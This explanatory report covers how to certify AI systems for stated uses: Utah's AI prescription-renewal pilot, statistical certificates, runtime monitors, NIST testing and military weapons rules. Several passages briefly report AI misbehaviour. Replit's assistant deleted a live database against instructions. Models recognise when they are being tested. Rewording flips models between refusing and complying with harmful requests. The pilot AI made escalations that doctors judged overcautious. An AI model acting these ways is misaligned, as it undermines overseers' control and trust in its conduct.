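In another randomised trial, *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, a symptom-checking app called Ada raised participants' self-triage accuracy from 53% to 65%, while ChatGPT left it almost unchanged at 54%. ChatGPT users recognised 91% of the emergencies after consulting it, up from 68% before, but the trial included too few emergencies to rule out chance.

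## Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Unlike ChatGPT Health, which only gives advice that the user can ignore, Doctronic's AI system in Utah decides whether a patient may renew a prescription. State officials launched the pilot on 6 January 2026 with a news release, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). At first a doctor approves every renewal, but the state plans to withdraw that check in stages if the system performs well. Staging the release this way provides evidence from real patients while someone can still catch mistakes.

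State and federal rules normally reserve prescribing for licensed professionals (Constantin, 2026, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*). A 2024 Utah law lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy temporarily suspend particular state rules so a company can test an AI system under supervision.

### The limits in the agreement

The terms are in Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in the title. It covers 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more. The main limits are:

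| Condition | Limit |
|---|---|
| Request | A 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal of a drug that a licensed clinician has already prescribed |
| Drugs | 192 listed drugs, with no controlled substances |
| Treatment | No new prescriptions and no changes to existing treatment |
| Repeats | A limited number before the patient must see a clinician, in person or by video |

The list includes vitamins, melatonin, antidepressants, blood thinners and flecainide, which controls heart rhythm. In May 2026 the state's AI office recommended removing flecainide. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical licensing board, reports that one drug has come off the list, which would leave 191.

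A request goes through several checks:

1. An outside company verifies the patient's identity.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the AI matches the name and reads the drug and dose.
3. The system looks up the patient in Surescripts, a national prescription database. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it passes the case to a doctor.
4. The AI asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
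5. The AI applies clinical guidelines. It either approves the renewal or escalates the case to a doctor licensed in Utah.

The AI must escalate any case that is complex, falls outside the guidelines or contains conflicting information. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor, and pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system.

These rules supply three of the four parts of an operating envelope: stated conditions, a way to detect when a case falls outside them, and a safe response when one does. Detection is the weakest of the three because much of it depends on what patients know and choose to report. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the objection that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, but the AI cannot.

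The fourth part, evidence of performance, was limited at the start. Doctronic's proposal cited a company study of 500 urgent-care video visits, in which the AI's treatment plan agreed with the doctor's in 99.2% of cases. But urgent care mostly involves new complaints, whereas a renewal depends on how a patient has done on a drug over months or years.

### Three stages of review

The agreement sets out three phases:

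- **Phase 1:** for the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every decision before a renewal goes to the pharmacy.
- **Phase 2:** for the next 1,000 patients, renewals go straight to the pharmacy and a doctor reviews every decision afterwards.
- **Phase 3:** doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Some press accounts of these numbers differ from the agreement. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review) reported that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, but the number in the agreement refers to patients, across all drugs together. *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* (Fierce Healthcare) described phase 2 as a 10% sample, but the agreement requires review of every decision in that phase.

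The difference matters for the riskier drugs. Reviewing 250 prescriptions in each of the list's nine classes would have meant 2,250 reviews. With 250 patients in total, there is on average little more than one per drug. If ten of them take blood thinners and all ten renewals are sound, the upper confidence bound on the rate of bad renewals for that class is still 26%.

The agreement also lists measures for each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but doesn't state what results are needed to pass. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) states that the system must show "consistent safety" before phase 2 begins. IDx-DR's trial had numerical targets before it started. Without such targets, Utah officials can decide what counts as good enough after they have seen the results.

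### The first five months

The state published results for the first five months in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommendations and considered 69% of the escalations appropriate. For every 1,000 requests, that works out as follows:

| AI's decision | Doctor agreed | Doctor did not agree |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | 655 | 65 (doctor wanted more information) |
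| Escalate (280) | 193 | 87 (doctor thought the AI too cautious) |

The escalations that doctors thought unnecessary take up time but do little direct harm. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state's view that overcaution is "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. The 65 disputed renewals matter more, because in phase 2 renewals like these would go to the pharmacy before any doctor saw them.

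Some accounts give an agreement rate of 97% instead of 91%. According to Fierce Healthcare, a second doctor reviewed the cases in which the first had asked for more information, such as a laboratory result. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two doctors approved. The second doctor therefore agreed with the AI in about two-thirds of the cases they reviewed.

The 97% figure is generous, because one approval is enough and the cases that the first doctor approved apparently got no second review. If both doctors had to approve, the figure could be at most 91%. According to the state's slides, reviewers also agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. To test that properly, two doctors would have to review the same random sample of all the cases without knowing what the AI had recommended.

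Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget reports the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. Phase 1 was still in progress, so under the agreement the results should cover no more than 250 patients, some with several prescriptions. If 250 patients made one request each, the AI would have recommended about 180 renewals, and the 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate would be about 86% to 94%.

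A further weakness of all these percentages is that the doctors judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, or the patient forgot to mention a new diagnosis, the doctor could approve the same mistake.

### What 250 patients can show about harm

About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page on the trial, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated its disagreements with doctors as posing at most "minor-to-moderate risk".

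If phase 1 ends with no serious harm among 250 patients, the rule of three gives an upper 95% confidence bound of 1.2% on the rate of serious harm, or about one patient in 83. If phase 2 also ends with no serious harm, the total would be 1,250 patients and the bound would fall to 0.24%, or about one in 400. The phase 1 bound applies to the AI and the doctor together, since a doctor approved each renewal. To get a bound for the AI alone, reviewers would have to count the recommendations that would have caused serious harm if nobody had stopped them.

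Whether 0.24% is good enough depends on how often ordinary renewals cause serious harm. A 6 May policy memo from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) compares the information that the AI and human prescribers have, but gives no rate of harm for either, so the table below shows what the state would need for three assumed rates.

| Assumed rate of serious harm in ordinary renewals | Renewals needed if none causes serious harm | Renewals needed in each group of a comparative trial |
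|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | About 12,400 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | About 124,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | About 1.24 million |

The middle column is the rule of three again, a test that a system only as safe as ordinary renewals would usually fail. The last column describes a trial that compares AI renewals with ordinary ones and tries to show that the AI does not double the rate of harm. If *p* is the ordinary rate, each group needs about

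*n* = 2(1.645 + 0.842)²/*p* ≈ 12.4/*p*

renewals. The 1.645 limits the chance of passing a system that does double the rate to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an equally safe system an 80% chance of passing.

Phases 1 and 2 together would not reach even the smallest number in the table unless patients averaged more than two renewals each. They can measure common problems, such as disagreements with doctors, but not rare disasters. Phase 3 could eventually reach the numbers in the table if the state tracked what happened to every patient. Reviewing only a sample of decisions would take much longer. At a 10% sampling rate, 30,000 reviews would require 300,000 renewals.

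Sampling would also be slow to reveal a new fault. Suppose the system handles 1,000 renewals a month, doctors check 100, and an update causes it to wrongly approve 1% of them. The sample would have a 65% chance of containing at least one of that month's ten bad renewals.

The system will probably be updated. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune it to approve more renewals, in response to escalations that doctors thought were too cautious. That would make the system more convenient, but the earlier reviews would apply to a more cautious version than the one in use. The count of cases should restart after such a change, as it should after a similar change to a driverless car.

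Refusing or delaying renewals also has risks. The state's memo cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. If an AI renewal keeps a patient on a heart drug they would otherwise have stopped taking, a fair comparison should count that benefit. But the state's page on the trial reported no robust evidence of benefits yet.

### The licensing board and the missing records

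On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the program immediately. They had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, because a patient may otherwise stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

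The state refused the next day. Officials said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was checking every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. This answers the board's concern about phase 1 but not about the later phases, when patients will receive drugs before a doctor reviews their case. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, wrote to the board in June supporting strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. The state has since set up a working group with the board.

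Critics also object that the AI can renew a prescription without seeing the patient's full health record. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but it does not reliably show laboratory results, blood pressure readings, a recent pregnancy or a hospital's decision to stop a drug. The patient's regular doctor may not know about the renewal. Doctronic leaves it to patients to tell their doctors, though it sends its refill data to Surescripts, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026).

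The state's AI office accepted much of this criticism in its May memo. It acknowledged that missing information matters most in treating chronic disease, which the pilot covers. But it pointed out that ordinary renewals are often based on limited information too. Doctors covering for colleagues approve refills in batches, and Utah pharmacists can give an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own records.

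The office considered requiring patients to share their records or accept a free video visit. It decided against this because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and the rule might shut out the people who would benefit most. It recommended instead that Doctronic encourage patients to do either, and note the reason if they decline.

The office argued in part that the drug list already left out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. But in the same memo, it called for recent laboratory results before the AI renews certain blood thinners, and for a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug. The original list was evidently less cautious than the office had assumed. The new conditions are an improvement because they rely on measurements rather than a patient's memory.

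Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In the memo, the office proposed removing the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot.

The published results come from reviews by Doctronic's own doctors, who may have a reason to be lenient. The state has begun an independent evaluation, which would be most useful if it included checking full health records and following up with patients, since rereading the AI's conversations would not reveal anything it failed to ask about. The pilot was still in phase 1 seven months after launch.

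### Federal law and new prescriptions

Utah can suspend only its own rules, so federal law still applies under the agreement. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that federal law does not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene. Doctronic's system therefore reached patients without the kind of FDA review that IDx-DR went through, and a change in federal policy could stop it.

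The state has approved more pilots. Legion Health's AI may renew some psychiatric drugs, but not antipsychotics or benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives. It must hand the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. The state's slides for the licensing board mention about 40 further proposals. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law professor, considers most of the drugs in Doctronic's pilot low risk but warns of "scope creep".

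The largest step so far came in October, when Utah allowed an AI system from Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Acne is a modest place to start, but a first prescription is a different task from a renewal. When a prescription is renewed, a clinician has already diagnosed the patient and chosen the drug, and the patient has already taken it. An AI writing a first prescription has to diagnose the patient and choose the drug itself, so a good record on renewals is little evidence that it can do so safely.

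## Proposals to certify general-purpose models for a stated use

Doctronic's system only renews prescriptions, and the company's agreement with Utah lists the drugs it may renew. Developers usually release general-purpose language models without a list of approved tasks, so the same model may write a poem for one user and advise another about chest pain. Since 2023, researchers have proposed ways to define an operating envelope for these models, certify a failure rate inside it, and detect when a system leaves it.

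### A separate approval for each use

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), written for the security company Trail of Bits, criticizes most audits for examining an AI model's general properties without considering where people will use it. A general-purpose model has so many uses, each with its own risks, that nobody can assess its safety as a whole. The paper proposes giving each use its own operational design domain (ODD), as engineers do for driverless cars.

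The argument draws an analogy with type certification in aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against requirements for that kind of aircraft and do not certify a generic vehicle for every purpose. By the same reasoning, a developer offering one model for both medical triage and tutoring would need two risk assessments. In a response to a US government consultation, Trail of Bits (2023) added that auditors should measure a system against verifiable claims about what it is supposed to do.

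Khlaaf's ODD has five categories. The right-hand column shows how Khlaaf fills them in for a skin cancer classifier whose training data contained too few images of darker skin.

| Category | What it covers | Skin cancer example |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The field of use, such as health, law or transport | Human health |
| Users and agents | Everyone involved, including people whose data the model uses and anyone overseeing it | End user |
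| Vector | The part of the system where the harm arises, from sensors to the user interface | Training data |
| Protected characteristics | Traits such as age, disability and race | Race |
| Assets | Things the organisation must protect, such as data, money and staff | Data |

Assessors check the combinations of categories for hazards, then rate each hazard's severity and frequency. Khlaaf rates one such hazard "critical" and "probable" because a classifier may miss cancers. The developer adds safeguards and repeats the ratings until the remaining risk is acceptable.

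The method's weak point is its frequency rating. Khlaaf leaves estimating likelihoods to future work, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. The method can reveal a hazard that a general audit would miss, but it does not produce a failure rate.

The categories are also less precise than the conditions in a car's ODD. Software can measure rainfall in centimetres an hour, but "human health" has no boundary that a monitor could detect. The developer of a triage chatbot would have to add measurable limits, such as the patient's age, the language and the facts the patient must supply. Khlaaf encourages developers to add such subcategories.

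The aviation analogy is also imperfect. The law requires pilots to stay within the limits in the flight manual, but a chatbot's users have no such duty and may ignore a notice that the chatbot is not for diagnosis.

### A statistical certificate

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a way to obtain the missing failure rate. Under their procedure, a public authority fixes two quantities before anyone tests the system. The first is the acceptable failure probability, *δ*. This is a value judgment, which they compare to setting a speed limit while knowing that some people will still die in crashes below it. The second is the input domain, *ε*, the range of variations, such as sensor noise or different phrasing, over which the system must keep giving the right answer. Regulators and developers would choose this range together, based on the variations they expect in use.

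Levy and Perl illustrate this with a camera that triggers a car's emergency brakes. The authority divides *δ* among the expected disturbances, allowing a higher failure rate for the rarer ones. With invented numbers, a limit of one failure in 10,000 decisions might divide up as follows:

| Disturbance | Share of decisions affected | Failures allowed when present | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
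| Sensor noise | 100% | 4 in 100,000 | 4 in 100,000 |
| Glare | 10% | 30 in 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 |
| Scratched lens | 1% | 300 in 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 |

The developer then tests the system with RoMA and its extension, gRoMA. Both methods use only the system's outputs, so they also work on networks that are too large for formal proof or whose internals are secret.

1. Draw a random sample of inputs that the network classifies correctly, such as photographs of pedestrians.
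2. Make many randomly altered copies of each photograph, all within *ε*, and run the network on them.
3. For each copy, record the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong answer. A high value means that the network is close to a mistake.
4. Test whether these values follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they do not, apply a standard mathematical transformation and test again.
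5. Use the curve to calculate the probability that a random alteration pushes the wrong answer over the threshold for an error.
6. Average this probability over all the photographs and add a margin for the luck of the sample. The system passes if the total is no higher than *δ*.

The bell curve lets the developer estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in the test. If the error threshold is six standard deviations above the average value, the curve gives a failure rate of about one in a billion, even if the developer made only 1,000 copies. But 1,000 values are too few to confirm the curve's shape that far out. Butler and Finelli ran into the same problem in 1993 when they extrapolated from the bugs they had found to the ones they had not. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and so lead to certifying an unsafe system.

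The margin in the last step comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. To keep the margin down to *δ* with 99% confidence, the developer needs

*n* = ln(100)/(2*δ*²)

photographs. Levy and Perl use aviation's one in a billion as the target for the brakes, which would require about 2.3 billion billion photographs. Even a target of one in 10,000 would require 230 million. A developer who simply counted errors and found none would need about 46,000 cases for the same target and confidence, because that calculation takes advantage of the clean record. Levy and Perl concede that the inequality is conservative and could prevent a safe system from passing.

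A more basic limitation is that the test begins with photographs the network already gets right. A network that missed one pedestrian in ten in perfect conditions could still pass, because the method never counts those misses. The certificate only bounds how often a disturbance makes a correct answer wrong, so a regulator would have to add the ordinary error rate to get the total error rate.

The braking example also mixes units, because the target is per hour of operation but the method estimates a probability per image. At ten images a second, the limit per image might have to be 36,000 times lower than the hourly target.

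### What the experiments found

Levy and Perl report no measurements from the braking system. Their evidence that the method is accurate comes from an earlier paper. *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) compared RoMA with an exact count of failures on small networks. The exact method finished on six artificial networks, and RoMA's estimates were all within one percentage point of the true failure rate. On one, the true rate was 10.6% and RoMA's estimate was 9.6%.

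This does not show that the method is accurate enough for very low failure rates, although Levy and Perl take it as confirmation that the method is accurate enough for safety-critical use. An error of one percentage point is ten million times larger than a failure rate of one in a billion. Levy and Perl also ran both methods on five ACAS Xu networks. RoMA finished each in about 10 to 15 minutes, but the exact count had not finished after 24 hours, so they could not check RoMA's answers on these networks.

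The study's language models were two versions of BERT, each with 110 million parameters, that label sentences as positive or negative. The models kept the right label for about 97% of sentences altered by replacing words with similar ones. However, the statistical guarantee applies only where the confidence values follow a bell curve, which they did for 82% of the original sentences with one model and 75% with the other.

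Typing errors were a harder case because the values did not follow a bell curve even after the transformation. Since there are only so many ways to replace one letter in a sentence, the researchers could test them all, and they found that the estimates were within 0.2 percentage points of the exact figures. The method may therefore work better than its theory guarantees, but a regulator could not rely on that in advance.

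Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the input domain until the values fit the curve, for example by testing synonyms instead of typing errors. This would make the mathematics valid but the certificate less useful, because patients will still make typing errors.

The certificate excludes inputs outside the domain, gradual changes in conditions and deliberate attacks. If conditions move outside *ε*, the certified failure rate no longer applies, so the system needs a runtime monitor to detect the change and switch to a safe fallback. The certificate also does not address fairness or whether anyone can explain the system's decisions. Levy and Perl leave the governance of general-purpose models as an open problem.

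### Checks while the system runs

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of such monitors for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software tools or controlling machines. Each layer of checks has a contract that guarantees a stated result with some probability if a stated assumption holds, and one layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption.

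In their example, a caregiver tells a robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 3 p.m., check on the residents, bring water if they need it, and not disturb anyone who is resting. A language model turns this into a plan, which goes through three layers:

- **User layer:** before the robot observes its surroundings, this layer compares the plan with the instruction, the rules and ethical limits. It rejects a plan that omits the water or takes the robot through a bathroom with its cameras on.
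- **Operational layer:** this layer uses sensor data to check whether current conditions are inside the ODD. It blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and limits the robot's speed in a dim corridor.
- **Functional layer:** this layer monitors the robot's movements continuously. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor, and limits the force of its arm when it hands over a glass.

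Bensalem and colleagues argue that a single filter cannot do all of this, because the necessary facts become available at different times. Even a thorough check of the plan will not show that Room 15 has just closed.

The robot is safe only if all three guarantees hold. If the layers succeed with probabilities *p*(U), *p*(O) and *p*(F), then

P(safe) ≥ *p*(U) + *p*(O) + *p*(F) − 2

Three layers that each succeed 99% of the time therefore ensure safety at least 97% of the time, whether or not their failures are independent. Adding layers does not increase reliability as adding a backup hydraulic system does, because each layer checks something different and cannot make up for another's failure. To keep the total failure rate below one in 10,000, each layer could fail no more than about once in 30,000 tasks. By the rule of three, showing that would take about 90,000 tasks without a failure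 for each layer.

Even that calculation assumes independent trials, but an agent's steps depend on what it did before. Bensalem and colleagues concede that nobody has yet adapted existing statistical methods to this problem. Their paper argues for an architecture but reports no test of one. It covers a single agent, so it does not address agents that mislead one another.

The researchers also admit that the guarantees may not hold under drift. If the building or its residents change, or the model begins to produce plans unlike those in the tests, the measured probabilities may no longer be right. The researchers would like each guarantee to weaken in proportion to how much conditions have changed, so that a small change does not make it worthless. This requires a way to measure the change. Engineers can measure changes in speeds and delays, but nobody has a suitable measure for changes in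 the meaning of a plan. A monitor might therefore detect a change without being able to calculate how much the guarantee has weakened.

A chatbot would benefit less from this design than a robot would. The robot's operational layer can check the corridor with its own sensors, but a medical chatbot usually has only the patient's account.

### Sampling open-ended text

A failure rate applies to some population of cases. For driverless cars and landing cameras, that population is fairly clear, such as miles on certain streets or approaches to certain runways. For a chatbot, it is every message that people will send. Nobody has an agreed list of these messages to sample from, and the mix changes with the users and the product. A developer can sample old conversations, but a failure rate measured on them may not apply to next year's users. Cases are much easier to define for a narrower product,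 such as Doctronic's system, which asks set questions about listed drugs.

Levy and Perl cite research by Gabriel Stanovsky and colleagues in which minor changes in wording or format made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time. A correct answer to one version of a question is therefore limited evidence that the model will answer other versions correctly.

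### Consistency and accuracy

Models can also give different answers to exactly the same question. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this by running each task several times. If an agent succeeds on a share *p* of the runs, its consistency on that task is

(2*p* − 1)²

which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The researchers average this over all the tasks.

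Suppose one agent always completes the same 80 of 100 tasks and always fails the other 20, while another has an 80% chance of completing each one. Both are 80% accurate, but the first has a consistency of 1 and the second only 0.36. If engineers can tell which 20 tasks the first agent fails, they can write an operating envelope that excludes them. They cannot do this for the second agent, because it may fail any of the tasks.

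Rabanser and colleagues used 12 such measures, which also cover changes of wording, faulty tools and calibration, to test 15 models on two benchmarks. Across models released over 24 months, accuracy improved considerably but overall reliability only slightly. Developers have since released newer models, but the result is a good reason not to infer reliability from a higher benchmark score.

The measure for rewording divides the agent's accuracy on reworded tasks by its accuracy on the originals, so it can miss changes in which tasks the agent completes. If rewording makes the agent fail ten tasks it used to complete and complete ten it used to fail, its accuracy is unchanged and it gets a perfect score, although the outcome changed on 20 tasks. Evaluators who want to know whether wording matters should compare the results task by task.

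### Long tasks and new versions

Errors accumulate when an agent takes many steps. If each step has an independent 1% chance of a mistake that the agent never corrects, a 50-step task succeeds only about 61% of the time. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends measuring everything an agent does during a task as well as the final result, because reliability depends on how the agent acts throughout. Most agent failures are harmless, but some are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions not to. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide the fact that an agent causes a disaster 1% of the time.

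Providers also replace their models often. Levy and Perl would require a new certificate after any material update, and Bensalem and colleagues would have to measure their probabilities again. If a provider releases a new version every three months, a hospital that needs 30,000 test cases would have to complete about 330 a day to finish before the next release. A trial with patients could not run that fast, but an automated test easily could, which is an advantage of methods that need only the model's outputs.

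Models also increasingly show signs of recognising when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

### Developers' published limits

Developers publish limits on high-stakes uses, mostly in their usage policies. OpenAI's policies of October 2025 prohibit customers from automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as medicine, law and critical infrastructure without human review. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 requires a qualified professional to review a model's advice to consumers in areas such as health care and law, and both rules apply regardless of how often the model is wrong.

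Measurements appear separately in system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, for example, gave scores on HealthBench but no upper bound on the error rate for a particular medical use. A hospital that read both documents would learn that a person must check the model's work, but not how many mistakes to expect.

### NIST's unpublished test data

Independent tests could supply some of the missing figures. In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a platform that tests models on data their developers have never seen. Outside organisations contribute the datasets, each with a task to perform, and developers volunteer their models (NIST, 2026). Keeping the data secret prevents models from being trained on them. NIST plans to name each model and publish its scores with measures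 of uncertainty.

The platform began with three tests and results from one example model, and NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* gives August 2026 as the start of the evaluation period. NIST hopes to expand it to hundreds of tests, but has not set dates. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes the first three:

| Task | Trials | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling quantum dots, tiny devices that trap single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
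| Checking variants in human genomes | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognising public safety events in images | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

The public safety test comes closest to a life-or-death decision, because a missed emergency can delay the response. It uses a type of measure that weights misses and false alarms differently.

If a model made no errors on the 3,000 images, the upper confidence bound on its error rate would still be one in 1,000, or about one in 400 if a buyer had picked it as the best of 100 models. Keeping the images secret also prevents a fire service from judging how closely they resemble its own.

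NIST is also drafting guidance for organisations that want to build their own tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the draft, which is open for comment until 6 October and offers a four-stage method as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests. This partly answers Khlaaf's complaint about audits without a stated use. But each organisation bases the evaluation on its own objectives, whereas Levy and Perl want a public authority to decide how many failures are acceptable.

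## Military testing rules and the proposed ban on some autonomous weapons

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. Patriot tracks airborne objects by radar and fires interceptor missiles at those it classifies as hostile. It used programmed rules rather than a trained model, but official investigations documented in unusual detail how field conditions differed from those its designers and trainers had assumed.

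### Patriot in Iraq

On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's display marked it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence. They had about a minute to decide according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, but under ten seconds according to Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), a US Army Research Laboratory report. According to both reports, the crew acted as they had been trained to.

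The British inquiry and the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, found several mismatches between expectations and the war:

| What designers, trainers or planners assumed | What happened in Iraq |
|---|---|
| Heavy missile attacks, which call for largely automatic operation | Nine enemy missiles in 30 days, among about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft |
| Any of the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide | A much narrower Iraqi threat; the broad criteria also fitted a Tornado coming in to land |
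| Friendly aircraft answer the IFF query | IFF performed very poorly, and the Tornado's had failed, probably without warning its crew |
| Batteries share information with headquarters and other units | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US |

The two mistaken shoot-downs were rare as a share of observations of friendly aircraft but common as a share of engagements. The Defense Science Board noted that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Two mistakes in two million observations would be a rate of one per million. But US units fired on only 11 targets, by Hawley's count, so 18% of their engagements hit friendly aircraft. In an attack by 900 enemy missiles, the same two mistakes would have been about 0.2% of engagements. A sepsis model has the same problem at a hospital with few sepsis cases, where most of its alerts are false.

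Hawley reports that a series of operational tests before the war had shown Patriot misclassifying aircraft and missiles. The developers did not fully fix the problem, and crews did not learn about it in training. The Army assumed that operators would catch the errors but never tested whether they could. Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had also trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft.

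The British inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The person who decided to fire had little independent information with which to question the display. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, supported by new software, displays and training. Hawley writes that when the Army later tested revised software, friendly-fire incidents were still far too frequent, partly because the crews' training had again fallen short.

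### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

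The directive requires realistic testing of both kinds. The tests must provide sufficient confidence that the weapon:

- works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures
- completes its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stops or asks the operator
- is robust enough to keep failures, and the harm they cause, to a minimum

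The second requirement is close to an operating envelope with a safe fallback. However, Scharre (2023), in an annotated copy of the directive, points out that the 2012 version required testing to "ensure" these results, a stricter standard than "provide sufficient confidence". The directive also sets no maximum failure rate, whereas aviation regulators publish one for each class of failure. Unintended attacks must stay within "acceptable levels", and officials establish the minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

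An adapting enemy makes any bound on a weapon's failure rate hard to support. The rule of three assumes that cases in service resemble those in the test, and an enemy tries to make sure they don't. Suppose a certain camouflage pattern always fools a weapon but appears in only one in 100,000 ordinary scenes. A test of 3,000 random scenes has about a 3% chance of including it, so if the other scenes cause no errors, the test will usually support an upper confidence bound of one failure in 1,000. An enemy that discovers the pattern can paint it on every target, and the weapon will then fail every time.

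Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The officials check the test results, the legal review, the training and the plan for monitoring the weapon in use. After a change to the weapon, its developers must test it again to confirm critical safety features still work. A substantial change in the weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures requires a new senior review. The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review if the military need is urgent.

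Some autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review, including supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by missiles and other equipment. Patriot would probably be exempt when it defends a base against missiles. Its testing would still have to meet the directive's standards, but senior officials would not have to review it.

The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander may exercise when deciding where and when to activate the weapon. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) explains that the directive does not require a person to approve each attack, although officials often say that US policy does.

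Outsiders can't easily check how well the reviews work. The Pentagon declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) noted that, as of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through such a review.

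### The 2026 rewrite and the testing offices

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was therefore 3 September. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, described the update as still pending in late July. Tan also points out that the military fields some weapons as semi-autonomous purely because of policy, although they could operate with full autonomy. The wording of the new directive matters a great deal because the military could make such a weapon autonomous without changing its hardware.

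The offices that would enforce any testing rules have lost staff or independence. The 2023 directive gives a central role to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office sets standards for realistic tests, approves test plans for major weapons and judges the results. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 46 people, about half its previous size. In August 2025, the Pentagon moved its chief AI office, which had reported to the deputy secretary, under the official in charge of research and engineering.

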